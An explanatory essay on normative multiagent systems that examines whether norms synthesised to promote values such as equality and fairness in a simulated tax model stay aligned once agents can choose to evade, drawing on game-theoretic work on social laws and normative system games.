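# Do value-aligned norms stay aligned when agents choose whether to comply?

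## Norms, values and the score that designers optimise

A multiagent system is a group of agents (computer programs, robots, people or a mixture) that act in a shared environment, so that what one does affects what the others can achieve. Bidders in an online auction are one example, and robots in a warehouse are another. In a normative multiagent system, rules regulate the agents' conduct much as laws regulate a human society. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre trace the first definition of the term to a 2005 workshop. Under that definition, the agents can decide whether to follow the rules, and the system specifies how far they may change the rules.

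More recently, researchers have begun to use such rules for value alignment, the task of making artificial intelligence respect human moral values. One approach is to write the values into each agent's reasoning, but that requires access to the agent's inner workings, and a trading platform's operator often did not build the programs that trade on it. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, therefore put the values into the rules of the shared environment, which the operator does control. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a survey of systems built from several language models, likewise argues that alignment has to cover how agents interact and how they are organised, and notes that few studies had addressed value alignment in such systems.

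In this literature, "norm" can mean a prescription, which is a rule that a designer or central authority hands down. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, give the example of a 20% income tax, under which a worker's money grows by 80% of their salary instead of all of it. "Norm" can also mean a convention, a pattern of behaviour that spreads through a population until nearly everyone follows it, as people might come to keep to the left on a road before there was a highway code. From here on, "norm" means the designer's prescription and "convention" means the emergent pattern. *Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2020), a short viewpoint paper, proposes that designers turn conventions into norms by encoding behaviour that has emerged among agents as explicit rules.

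Many norms contain numbers, such as a tax rate, the chance of an audit or the size of a fine. A normative system is the full set of norms in force with all those numbers fixed, so two tax codes that differ only in the fine are two normative systems. Norm synthesis is an automated search for the normative system that best meets a stated objective. Early work, such as the "social laws" that Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in the 1990s, aimed to keep teams of robots out of one another's way. Researchers began using norm synthesis to promote moral values more recently.

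### Gates and fines

A designer who wants agents to obey a norm can remove the choice to violate it, which is called regimentation, or impose sanctions, which are penalties for detected violations. The usual example of regimentation is a metro gate that opens only for a valid ticket. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this gate with a train that anyone can board without a ticket, at the risk of meeting an inspector.

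Under sanctions, a passenger can compare the fare with the expected fine. Suppose a ticket costs 3 euros, an inspector checks one journey in twenty, and the fine is 50 euros. Travelling without a ticket then costs 2.50 euros on average, so a passenger who cares only about money will not buy one. A fine of 80 euros raises the average to 4 euros, and the same passenger will buy a ticket.

According to Grossi and colleagues, regimentation makes a violation impossible, while enforcement makes it irrational. Montes and Sierra treat regimentation as the extreme case of sanctions in which the authority detects every violation. The two definitions are not quite equivalent. If the inspector checked every journey but the fine were only 2 euros, the passenger would still save a euro by not buying a ticket.

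Regimentation does not work for every norm. Obligations to act are hard to regiment, as Andrighetto and colleagues observe, because the designer would have to force an autonomous agent to perform the action. No gate can make a borrower return a library book on time, for example. A gate can stop people from entering, but a determined passenger can still break it. Even where regimentation is feasible, there is a case for leaving agents free to choose. Designers cannot foresee every circumstance, as Grossi and colleagues point out, and an agent who is free to violate a norm can respond to the circumstances its designer missed.

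### Turning a value into a number

A computer needs a numerical measure of equality to search for norms that promote it. Montes and Sierra describe the society as a set of states, each a complete description of the system at one moment, and the agents' actions move it from one state to the next. A path p is a sequence of these moves, and its outcome, out(p), is the last state it reaches. For each value v, the designer writes a function f_v that gives every state a grade between −1 and 1. A state graded near −1 strongly opposes the value, one graded 0 is neutral, and one graded near 1 strongly promotes it.

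The function belongs to one setting only. Equality in a tax system may concern the spread of wealth, while in a household it may concern who does the chores, and the designer has to decide this before the search starts. For wealth, Montes and Sierra use the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. Their grade for equality is 1 minus twice the Gini index. Take a society of two agents. If each ends with 50 coins, the index is 0 and the grade is 1. If one ends with 25 and the other with 75, the index is 0.25 and the grade 0.5. (With two agents the index cannot exceed one half, so this toy grade never falls below 0.)

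Chance, and the agents' own decisions, mean that the same norms can lead to different outcomes. The alignment score of a normative system N for a value v is therefore an expected value:

Algn(N, v) = E[ f_v( out(P_N) ) ]

P_N stands for the random path that the society follows under N. If six runs in ten end with 50 coins each and the other four end with 25 and 75, the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Montes and Sierra estimate the score by simulation, with 500 runs of ten steps for each normative system they test. Only the last state counts, so a society that passes through years of extreme inequality and ends with equal wealth scores 1. Montes and Sierra mention the average or the minimum grade along the path as alternatives for a designer who objects to that.

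Norm synthesis then becomes an optimisation problem:

N* = argmax Algn(N, v), where N ranges over all the normative systems in the search space

Montes and Sierra use a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding, to search the permitted settings of the numbers in the norms. It starts from 100 normative systems with random settings, draws two at random and keeps the better one as a parent, finds a second parent in the same way, and blends their numbers into new candidates. The five best of the old generation replace the five worst of the new one, so the best score never falls. Montes and Sierra chose this method because the score comes from a simulation, and there is no formula whose slope could guide the search. Each generation takes about half a million simulated steps, because each of the 100 candidates is run 500 times for ten steps. The algorithm stops once a candidate scores above 0.9,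 after 500 generations, or after 50 without improvement. The normative system it returns, N*, has a high score, but a better one may exist.

### Best responses and equilibrium

Whether an agent obeys a norm may depend on what other agents do, and game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such choices. A strategy is a player's full plan of action, and a best response is a strategy that serves a player best given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player gains by changing only its own.

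Grossi and colleagues describe a small game between an enforcer and an agent subject to a norm. The enforcer's duty is to punish violations and reward compliance, and an enforcer who neglects this duty does the opposite. Each cell of the table lists the agent's payoff first and the enforcer's second.

| | Enforcer neglects its duty | Enforcer does its duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent violates** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
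| **Agent complies** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent receives a payoff of 1 for violating the norm and 0 for complying if the enforcer neglects its duty, and the reverse if the enforcer does its duty. The enforcer receives 1 for doing its duty and 0 for neglecting it, whatever the agent does. The enforcer therefore does its duty and the agent complies, which is the only Nash equilibrium.

The result depends on the enforcer's payoffs, which Grossi and colleagues let the designer set. If punishing a violator is instead unpleasant, so that the enforcer's payoff in the top right cell is −1 rather than 1, compliance with a dutiful enforcer is still an equilibrium. But violation with a negligent enforcer is now one too, because the agent would drop from 1 to 0 by complying, and the enforcer from 0 to −1 by punishing. The norm is the same in both equilibria, and the definition of Nash equilibrium gives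 no reason to expect one over the other.

### Norms as rules and norms as solutions

Game theorists bring norms into their models in two places. The first is the definition of the game, where norms determine which actions the players have and what follows from each combination of actions. Whoever writes these norms does not need to know what the players want. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that works backwards from a desired result to rules that produce it, treats norms this way. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took the phrase "rules of the game" literally in this sense. The approach usually assumes that players follow the rules, which is a strong idealisation of how institutions work.

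In the second view, a norm is a solution to a game that already exists. Thomas Schelling and David Lewis took this view in the 1960s, though they describe something closer to a convention than to a prescription. Once most drivers keep left, keeping left is each driver's best response, and the pattern holds without police. But not every equilibrium is a norm. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Mutual betrayal is therefore the equilibrium, but nobody would call it a norm, and both players would prefer mutual cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, Edna Ullmann-Margalit's 1977 work treated norms as the remedy for such situations. *Game-theoretic accounts of social norms* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2020) explains how the remedy could work: people prefer to conform when they hold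 certain beliefs and expectations. There is no settled model. According to *Modeling Norm-Governed Communities with Conditional Games*, by Ross, Stirling and Tummolini, most social scientists accept that informal norms limit which equilibria are available, but economists tend to derive those norms from individual preferences, while a broader tradition in social theory does not.

The train example shows how the two roles fit together. The designer chooses the fare, the inspection rate and the fine, which define a game. Whether passengers buy tickets depends on the equilibrium they reach in that game, which the designer can influence but does not choose.

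### Where behaviour enters the score

Nobody can compute the alignment score without assuming something about how agents behave, because, as Montes and Sierra state, the norms and the agents' decision-making together determine how the society moves from one state to the next. The symbol P_N in the score refers only to the norms. In the earlier version of the measure, Sierra and colleagues gave every path the same weight, but they acknowledged that in reality agents are more likely to choose some actions than others. In Montes and Sierra's example, a simulated tax system, 10 of the 200 agents always try to evade and the other 190 always pay, whatever the rates and fines. They describe this as a simplification that their method does not require, and they expect the best normative system to depend on how agents reason.

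Suppose that, in the two-agent society, one normative system scores 0.8 and a rival scores 0.7 when agents always pay their taxes, so the search picks the first. Now suppose agents can choose whether to pay, and that they gain by evading under the first system, so that only two runs in ten end with equal wealth and the other eight end with 25 and 75 coins. Its score falls to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If agents do not gain by evading under the rival, it keeps its 0.7 and would have been the better choice. The designer's score depends on behaviour, which may itself depend on the norms being scored. The question is whether norms that score best when behaviour is fixed still promote the value once every agent plays a best response to them and to the other agents.

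## A tax example in which evasion pays

Montes and Sierra test their search on the simulated tax system with 200 agents, ten of them fixed evaders. Each agent starts with a random wealth between 0 and 100. The model ranks the agents by wealth and splits them into five groups of 40, from the poorest (group 1) to the richest (group 5).

At each step, every agent owes a fraction of its current wealth (not its income), and the fraction depends on its group. The authority catches each evader with probability p. Evaders who are caught pay the tax plus a fine, whose size depends on a number f, and the rest pay nothing. No agent pays more than it owns. All payments go into a common fund, which grows by 5%. Each group then receives a fixed share of the fund, which its members divide equally, evaders included. Agents can change groups as their wealth changes. The run ends after ten steps.

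A normative system here consists of twelve numbers: five tax rates, five shares of the fund, p and f. The tax rates, the shares and f can range from 0 to 1, and the shares must sum to 1. Montes and Sierra cap p at 1/2 because real tax authorities struggle to catch evaders.

They score these systems for two values. Equality uses the Gini index, as before. Fairness means that evaders should end up poor, and its grade is

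f_fair = 2 × (share of evaders who are in group 1) − 1

The fairness grade is 1 if all ten evaders finish in the poorest fifth and −1 if none do. The combined grade is the product of the equality and fairness grades, made negative if both are negative. Without taxes nobody's wealth changes, so the equality grade stays at 0.34 and the fairness grade at −0.59. The fairness grade is close to −0.6 because each evader has a one in five chance of starting in the poorest fifth.

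### What the search found

Montes and Sierra ran the search once for each value and once for the combined grade. These are the best normative systems it found, with tax rates and shares listed from group 1 to group 5.

| | Equality | Fairness | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment score** | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| **Tax rates (%)** | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 |
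| **Shares of the fund (%)** | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 |
| **Detection probability p** | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| **Fine f** | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

The equality system taxes all groups at similar rates, so richer agents pay more coins, and it returns a similar amount to most agents. The fairness system takes about 70% of the two richest groups' wealth at every step, because evaders who escape detection tend to rise into those groups. It gives the largest share of the fund to the middle group, where most agents pay their taxes. Group 1 pays and receives almost nothing, so an evader who falls into it tends to stay there.

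The equality system does little to punish evaders, and its fairness score is −0.28. Montes and Sierra plot the agents' final wealth in one sample run and observe that most evaders have become the richest individuals in the society. In an earlier version of the work, *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (2021), they claim only that some evaders end up well above the average law-abiding agent. A score of −0.28 means that 36% of evaders finish in the poorest group, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Evasion under these norms is therefore a gamble that can leave an agent among the poorest or the richest.

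Detection and fines contribute little to the equality score. Montes and Sierra measure this with the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result. They reset the norms to their no-tax settings, restore them in every possible order, and average the improvement each one brings. Equality rises by 0.61, from 0.34 to 0.95. The tax rates account for 0.50 of that, the detection probability for 0.07 and the fine for 0.01.

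Much of this happens because the agents' behaviour is fixed. Only ten agents in 200 ever pay a fine, and they keep evading however high it is. A higher fine takes more money from those ten but does not persuade anyone to pay tax, so raising it does little to improve equality, which the search optimises.

### When paying is cheaper than evading

Suppose instead that each agent can decide at every step whether to pay. Montes and Sierra do not calculate what an agent would do in this case, but their rules and settings are enough for someone else to calculate it.

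Start by reading f as a surcharge on the tax owed, so that f = 0.61 means that a detected evader pays 161% of the tax. A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the average amount it pays, compares two costs. If it owes T coins, paying costs T. Evading costs nothing when it escapes and (1 + f)T when it does not, which is p(1 + f)T on average. The agent therefore pays only if

p(1 + f) ≥ 1

Under the equality system, an agent in group 5 with 90 coins owes 27%, or 24.30 coins. If it evades, the authority catches it 44% of the time and charges it 24.30 × 1.61 = 39.12 coins, so it pays 17.21 coins on average and saves about 7. The value of p(1 + f) is 0.44 × 1.61 ≈ 0.71 under this system, 0.45 × 1.56 ≈ 0.70 under the fairness system, and 0.31 × 1.77 ≈ 0.55 under the system for both values.

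A longer search would not have helped, because no normative system in the search space makes a risk-neutral agent strictly prefer to pay a tax. Since p cannot exceed 1/2 and f cannot exceed 1, p(1 + f) reaches 1 only when both are at their limits, and there the agent is indifferent between paying and evading.

The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968, treating it as a choice in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the probability and severity of punishment. Because he also counted the cost of catching and punishing offenders, he did not think a society should try to prevent every offence. The tax model has no such cost, and only the limit on p stops the authority from catching everybody.

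Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the approach to income tax in 1972. In their model, a taxpayer decides how much income to declare, and pays a penalty rate on any undeclared income that an investigation uncovers. The taxpayer hides at least some income if the probability of investigation, p, times the penalty rate is less than the tax rate. If the penalty rate is the tax rate times (1 + f), this becomes p(1 + f) < 1, the same condition as before.

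Allingham and Sandmo's condition also holds for taxpayers who dislike risk, because they can hide an amount so small that the risk hardly matters. Evaders in the tax model hide everything, so a sufficiently cautious agent might pay even when p(1 + f) is below 1. A moderately cautious agent in group 5 still evades under the equality system, leaving redistribution aside. If it pays, it keeps 73% of its wealth. If it evades, it has a 56% chance of keeping everything and a 44% chance of keeping about 57%. Economists often model moderate caution with logarithmic utility, under which losing half of one's wealth hurts as much as doubling it pleases. With that utility, evading is worth as much as keeping 78% for certain, which is more than the 73% left after paying.

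### If the fine is a share of wealth

The published description of the fine allows another interpretation. Montes and Sierra write that a detected evader owes the evaded tax plus "the additional fraction given by fine", without saying what it is a fraction of. Their earlier paper describes the fine as the evaded taxes plus "some additional percentage", which suggests a percentage of the tax. But the tax rates are fractions of wealth, so f could also be a further fraction of wealth.

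In that case, an agent with tax rate t loses a fraction t + f of its wealth if the authority catches it, or all of its wealth if t + f is more than 1. It pays only if

t ≤ p × min(t + f, 1)

If caught evading, the agent with 90 coins would now owe 24.30 coins in tax and 54.90 in fines. Evasion would cost it 0.44 × 79.20 = 34.85 coins on average, which is more than the tax, so it would pay. Agents in the other four groups would pay as well, and the equality system would deter everyone from evading.

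The other two systems would still fail. An evader can lose at most all its wealth, so its average loss is at most p times its wealth. If the tax rate is higher than p, evading is cheaper than paying, however large the fine is and however the designer defines it. The fairness system taxes groups 4 and 5 at 72% and 66%, but catches evaders 45% of the time. The combined system taxes groups 2 to 5 at between 56% and 79%, but catches evaders 31% of the time. Agents in all these groups do better by evading.

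So only the equality system depends on what f means, and its fairness score helps show which meaning is more likely. If f is a share of wealth, an evader caught in the last step would lose between 81% and 96% of its wealth, while the equality norms would leave the agents who pay with nearly equal amounts. Even after redistribution, that evader would almost certainly be in group 1, the poorest group. The authority catches 44% of evaders in the last step, so at least about 44% of evaders should finish in group 1, which would make the fairness score −0.12 or higher. Montes and Sierra report −0.28, which corresponds to 36% of evaders in group 1. That is too low for a fine on wealth, but it is compatible with a surcharge on the tax, under which a rich evader can be caught and still stay out of group 1. The scores therefore suggest a surcharge, though the Python code that Montes and Sierra published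 is the definitive source for the rule.

### What a one-step calculation leaves out

An agent that pays tax gets some of it back, because its payment increases the fund that its group shares. Under the equality system, group 4 receives the largest share of the fund, 26%, and divides it among 40 agents. A member who pays one coin adds 1.05 coins to the fund and gets back 1.05 × 0.26 / 40 of a coin, or less than 1%. It also gets back the same proportion of any fine it pays. The cost of paying and the expected cost of evading therefore shrink by the same factor, and the condition p(1 + f) ≥ 1 does not change.

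Moves between groups matter more, because an agent that evades successfully keeps more wealth and may rise into a group with a different tax rate and a different share of the fund. Under the equality system, members of group 5 receive only half as much from the fund as members of group 4, a difference of about 19% of average wealth. Evasion saves a member of group 4 about 10% of its own wealth on average. If evading moves an agent near the boundary into group 5, the agent could therefore lose more in the next step than it saved.

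Thus p(1 + f) alone does not determine whether evasion is the best plan over all ten steps. But if agents look only one step ahead and the fine is a surcharge on the tax, evading is the best response whatever the others do, and all 200 agents evade at the Nash equilibrium.

### Scores when everyone evades

The scores of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.66 measure alignment under fixed behaviour, where agents do not respond to the norms. Alignment at equilibrium is the score after agents have adapted their strategies to the norms. Independent calculations for a society of 200 evaders show that the two scores can differ greatly in the tax model.

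Fairness is the easier score to calculate. The poorest group always has 40 members, and if everyone evades, all 40 are evaders. The share of evaders in group 1 is then 40/200, and the score is

2 × (40/200) − 1 = −0.6

Every normative system scores −0.6, whatever its tax rate, fine or detection probability, so a search would have no basis for choosing one. Montes and Sierra point out that their definition of fairness allows a perfect score only if there are no more evaders than places in the poorest group, and that a designer would otherwise have to change it. With 80 evaders, for instance, the best possible score is 0. The definition also gives no score to a tax code that deters everyone, because the share of evaders in the poorest group is then zero divided by zero.

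Equality does depend on the norms, but evasion reduces it too. Suppose a simplified version of the equality system has a 27% tax rate for everyone, equal shares of the fund and no growth. If all 200 agents pay, every wealth gap shrinks by 27% at each step, and only 4% of it remains after ten steps. The Gini index falls from 1/3 to about 0.014, and the score is 0.97.

If all 200 agents evade and f is a surcharge on the tax, a random 44% of them lose 43% of their wealth at each step and the rest lose nothing. Redistribution narrows the differences in wealth, while chance differences in who is caught widen them. With wealth measured in units of its average, redistribution and payments together multiply the variance by 0.70 at each step, and chance adds 0.047, so the variance settles near 0.047 / 0.30 ≈ 0.156. The standard deviation is then 39% of average wealth, compared with 58% at the start.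 The Gini index is about 0.2 and the score about 0.6. The norms still reduce inequality, but much less than they do when behaviour is fixed.

A designer could repair the equality system by raising the fine. With p at 0.44, any surcharge above 127% makes payment cheaper than evasion for a risk-neutral agent. The highest tax rate is 35%, so at a surcharge just above 127% a detected evader would owe at most about 80% of its wealth, and the rule against debt would not limit the fine. The search could not find this solution because it only considered surcharges up to 100%. No fine would be enough to repair the fairness system. The designer would have to cut the tax rates of groups 4 and 5, which drive evaders out of the top groups.

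In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the use of statistical models of the economy to compare policies. The models described how people had behaved under past policies. Lucas argued that people's decisions depend on the policy in force, so a new policy changes the relationships the forecast relies on. A search over tax codes has the same problem when it assumes that 190 of 200 agents will pay, whether the tax rate is 1% or 79%.

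### Fixed behaviour as a simplification

Montes and Sierra fixed the agents' behaviour to keep the example focused on the search. They describe the example as assuming regimentation, although the ten evaders break the tax norm at every step. Neither the evaders nor the payers choose whether to comply.

As they point out, the method does not need this simplification. The genetic algorithm needs only a score for each candidate, whether or not the simulated agents adapt. In the tax model, however, adaptive agents would not be enough, because the limits on p and f exclude any normative system that gives risk-neutral agents a reason to pay. A designer would also have to change the search space.

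A later paper, *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, Renan de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023), uses the same model to search for tax codes that promote up to five values at once, some of which belong to particular groups of citizens. For example, the richest group wants as large a share of total wealth as possible, and the poorest wants a low tax rate. Each citizen is still marked as an evader or not, and the number of evaders varies at random. Members of the richest group who are not marked as evaders therefore pay their taxes even when evasion would make them richer. The agents' interests affect the designer's objectives but not the agents' own decisions about compliance.

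*Computer system simulates the behavior of tax evaders* (2014), a news report on a model from the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, describes simulated taxpayers who can choose whether to evade. The researchers use the model to find out what motivates evasion and which measures reduce it, such as more frequent and more effective inspections. Inspections in that model can change how many people evade, whereas in Montes and Sierra's they change only how much money the ten evaders lose.

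Montes and Sierra expect the best normative system to depend on the mix of reasoning among the agents. They compare this expectation with the results of Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2016), whose *Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes* models and measures how norms affect agents that make a sequence of decisions. A Markov decision process describes an agent that moves between states by choosing actions, where each result has a known probability and a reward. In the normative version, each norm has a probability that the authority will detect a violation.

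In an earlier paper, *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski model a self-interested agent that breaks a norm when it expects a higher reward from breaking it than from complying. The model includes the reactions to violations, so the agent can work out how a sanction would affect both its immediate reward and its later options.

In the tax model, this approach would go beyond the one-step condition. An agent's state would include its wealth and its group, and the agent could calculate whether a coin saved today is worth a smaller share of the fund tomorrow. To do this, it would need to forecast what the other 199 agents do, since the size of the fund and the boundaries between the groups depend on their behaviour. That forecast is easy if the other agents' behaviour is fixed, but if they are making the same calculation, each agent's best plan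 depends on all the others' plans.

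## Compliance as a game among the agents

In the early 1990s, computer scientists faced a simpler case of interdependent plans when they wanted robots with different programmers to share a floor. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) proposed the social law, a set of restrictions that every programmer accepts in advance. If all robots keep to the right of the path, for example, no two of them meet head-on, and each programmer still decides where their own robot goes. The social law is a compromise between two extremes. One programmer could control every robot, but that is unrealistic in a building where a hundred people each program their own. The robots could instead negotiate whenever their paths crossed, but they might then spend most of their time negotiating.

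Shoham and Tennenholtz designed traffic laws for robots on a square grid. When the robots cannot sense one another, a law can require all of them to keep moving along a single winding route that passes through every cell and returns to its start. No two robots collide, and each one eventually reaches any target. But on a ten-by-ten grid the route has 100 steps, so a robot must travel 99 steps to reach the cell directly behind it. For robots that can see the neighbouring cells, they designed a looser law, with one-way streets and a first-come, first-served rule at junctions, which lets robots plan nearly optimal paths.

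Both laws prevent collisions only if every programmer obeys, a strong condition that Shoham and Tennenholtz state openly. With three robots on the ten-by-ten grid, the cell behind a robot is almost always empty, so a programmer who is paid per delivery would be tempted to let the robot take one illegal step back instead of 99 legal steps forward. If all three programmers do this, the laws no longer guarantee that the robots won't collide.

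### Laws that nobody gains by breaking

In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that the theory assumed obedience, and that agents with different designers might find some laws irrational to follow. He therefore looked for stable laws, which neither agent has a reason to break while the other obeys. His agents judge each action by its worst possible result, as a contractor might after promising a client a certain number of finished tasks.

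A small example shows how such a law works. Two robots can each take aisle A or aisle B, and either aisle earns a robot 1 point. Each can instead take a shortcut, which earns 5 points if the other robot is in aisle A and 0 if it is in aisle B. If the law tells both robots to take aisle A, each knows where the other will be and can earn a certain 5 points from the shortcut, so both have a reason to break the law. If the law forbids only the shortcut, a robot that takes it could earn nothing because the other may be in aisle B. A cautious robot will therefore obey and take the guaranteed 1 point from an aisle.

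The law that leaves the robots more freedom is the more stable of these two, because a robot cannot exploit behaviour it cannot predict. A rule that sends both robots down aisle B would also be stable here. Tennenholtz proves more generally that some games have stable laws even though no rule that fixes every agent's action is stable. In other games, no law is stable.

The result depends on how cautious the robots are. A robot that thinks the other is equally likely to choose either aisle expects 2.5 points from the shortcut, so it breaks the law. By the same kind of reasoning, a risk-neutral taxpayer evades when the authority catches too few evaders.

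### Forbidden moves and ranked goals

In Tennenholtz's model, agents choose an action once and receive a numerical payoff. *Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) studies systems that run forever, with agents that care about what happens along the way. It builds the game in five steps.

The game is built on a graph whose points are the possible states of the system and whose arrows are the possible moves between them. Each arrow belongs to the agent that can make the move, and only one agent moves at a time.

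A normative system is any set of forbidden arrows that leaves every state with at least one legal arrow, so that the system never gets stuck. The model has no fines or inspectors. If everyone complies, the system behaves as if the forbidden arrows were not in the graph.

Each agent has a list of goals, ranked from least to most desired. Ågotnes and colleagues write the goals in Computation Tree Logic, a formal language for statements about branching futures. It can express that something will happen whatever the agents do, or that it might happen if they make the right moves. The lowest goal, number 0, is always true.

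An agent's utility is the number of the highest goal that the graph guarantees, and goals further down the list don't affect it. These numbers only rank outcomes for one agent. A utility of 6 is better than 4 for the same agent, but comparing or adding different agents' utilities is meaningless.

In the last step, each agent chooses whether to comply with the normative system or defect. The designer erases the forbidden arrows of the agents that comply and leaves those of the agents that defect. Each agent's payoff is its utility in the resulting graph minus its utility in the original one. If every agent defects, the graph stays the same, so all payoffs are 0.

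### A resource that two agents want

Ågotnes and colleagues illustrate the game with a resource that only one agent can hold at a time. In one state agent 1 has the resource, and in the other agent 2 has it. Whoever has it can keep it or hand it over, so there are four possible transitions, counting those that stay in the same state. Either agent may start with the resource, and a goal counts as guaranteed only if it holds in both cases. The agents have matching lists of goals, since each wants the resource for as long as possible.

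| Goal | What the agent wants |
|---|---|
| **0** | Nothing (always true) |
| **1** | It might get the resource at some point |
| **2** | There is a course of events in which getting the resource always remains possible |
| **3** | It might at some point hold the resource and never lose it again |
| **4** | Whatever happens, getting the resource always remains possible |
| **5** | Events might reach a point after which it is certain to hold the resource for ever |
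| **6** | Whatever happens, it will get the resource again and again |
| **7** | Whatever happens, events will reach a point from which it could hold the resource for ever |
| **8** | It holds the resource from the start and for ever |

The definition of goal 7 used here comes from Ågotnes's lecture slides *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems* (2012). The 2007 formula is stricter and does not produce the payoffs printed beside it.

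Without any norm, both agents have a utility of 4. Each agent can always still get the resource, but neither is certain to, because the other might keep it forever.

The even-handed norm forbids both agents from keeping the resource. If both comply, the resource changes hands at every step, so each agent gets it again and again (goal 6) and gains 2 compared with having no norm. If only agent 1 complies, it always hands the resource over, while agent 2 may keep it. Agent 2 then rises to goal 7 and gains 3, while agent 1 stays at goal 4 and gains nothing. Each cell below lists agent 1's payoff first and agent 2's second.

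| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 complies** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents prefer mutual compliance to having no norm. But if the other agent complies, defecting earns 3 instead of 2, so mutual compliance is not a Nash equilibrium. The table resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that an agent facing a defector gets 0 whether it complies or defects. As a result, the other three cells are all equilibria, including the two in which one agent complies alone and gains nothing from it.

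The failure depends on how the agents rank their goals. With the original version of goal 7, a defector would reach only goal 6, which it already achieves by complying, so the even-handed norm would be stable. The two versions of goal 7 differ in a single formula about long-term control of the resource.

### Three tests for a norm

Ågotnes and colleagues define three properties that a designer might want a normative system to have.

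A normative system is individually rational if every agent is better off when everyone complies than with no norms. The even-handed norm has this property. Agents have no reason to accept a normative system that lacks this property, but individual rationality does not ensure that they will comply.

A normative system is Pareto efficient if no other system would make every agent better off. Economists usually use a stricter definition, which also requires that no other system would make at least one agent better off without making any worse off.

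A normative system is a Nash implementation if it forbids at least one move and compliance by everyone is a Nash equilibrium. (Mechanism design uses the term for rules whose equilibria produce the outcomes that the designer wants.) For every agent i, the following must hold:

u_i(everyone complies) ≥ u_i(everyone except i complies)

This test considers only an agent that defects alone. It also counts a tie as a pass, so an agent may be indifferent between complying and defecting. Ågotnes and colleagues write that a Nash implementation gives every agent a positive incentive to comply, but their inequality guarantees only that no agent has an incentive to defect alone.

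### Testing all eight norms

The model has four arrows, and a normative system must leave at least one legal arrow in each state, so there are eight normative systems besides the empty one. Ågotnes and colleagues list the agents' utilities under each, but they apply the Nash test only to the even-handed norm. The results for the other seven come from an independent calculation using those utilities, with two values of 8 changed to 7, as in the 2012 slides. Neither agent can reach goal 8, because the other may have the resource at the start. The change does not affect which norms pass the test.

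| Norm | Utilities if both comply (agent 1, agent 2) | Agent 1 if it alone defects | Agent 2 if it alone defects | Nash test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 must hand over** | 4, 7 | 4 | no rule to break | passes |
| **2 must hand over** | 7, 4 | no rule to break | 4 | passes |
| **Both must hand over** | 6, 6 | 7 | 7 | fails |
| **1 must keep** | 5, 0 | 4 | no rule to break | passes |
| **2 must keep** | 0, 5 | no rule to break | 4 | passes |
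| **1 must hand over, 2 must keep** | 0, 7 | 0 | 7 | passes |
| **2 must hand over, 1 must keep** | 7, 0 | 7 | 0 | passes |
| **Both must keep** | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | passes |

Seven of the eight norms are stable, and the exception is the even-handed norm. It is also the only individually rational norm in the table, because every other norm gives at least one agent no more than the 4 it gets without norms. So no norm in this example is both stable and better for both agents than having no norms.

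Being a Nash implementation is a weak requirement. Under the norm that obliges both agents to keep the resource, whoever starts with it has it forever. Since either agent may start without it, neither can be sure that getting it is even possible, and both fall from 4 to 0. Yet the norm is a Nash implementation, because if agent 1 defects, it only becomes free to give the resource away, which does not help it get the resource from agent 2.

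The agents could reach this outcome by sensible steps. If neither complies, both have 4. If agent 1 then complies alone, it rises to 5, because it is now certain to hold the resource forever once it gets it. Agent 2 falls to 0 and stays there whether or not it complies, so it loses nothing by complying too. If it does, agent 1 also falls to 0. Complying never leaves an agent worse off than defecting, whatever the other does. Every combination is an equilibrium except the one in which both defect, which is the only one that leaves both at 4.

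A designer might object to ties and require that every agent with a rule to follow loses by breaking it. Only two norms meet this stricter requirement, the one that obliges agent 1 to keep the resource and the one that obliges agent 2 to keep it. Each lets one agent hold the resource for ever, which gives that agent 5 and the other 0. Both agents would prefer the even-handed norm, which fails the requirement but would give 6 even to the agent that otherwise gets 5.

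Agent 1 gains from a rule that restricts only its own moves, even though it could always keep the resource without the rule. This is because the utilities depend on what is guaranteed in the graph, which leaves the agent's own future moves open. The rule removes the possibility that agent 1 will later hand over the resource. An agent that trusted its own future decisions would gain nothing from the rule and would be indifferent between complying and not complying.

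Bad norms can pass the Nash test in much larger systems too. Ågotnes and colleagues distinguish goals about what must happen in every possible future from goals about what might happen in some future. Erasing arrows removes possible futures, so it can never make a goal about every future false. If all the agents' goals are about every future, an agent that complies erases more arrows and still achieves every goal it would have achieved by defecting. Every normative system then passes the Nash test, even a bad one. If warehouse robots want only to avoid collisions, a norm that keeps them all parked is a Nash implementation, even though no parcels are delivered.

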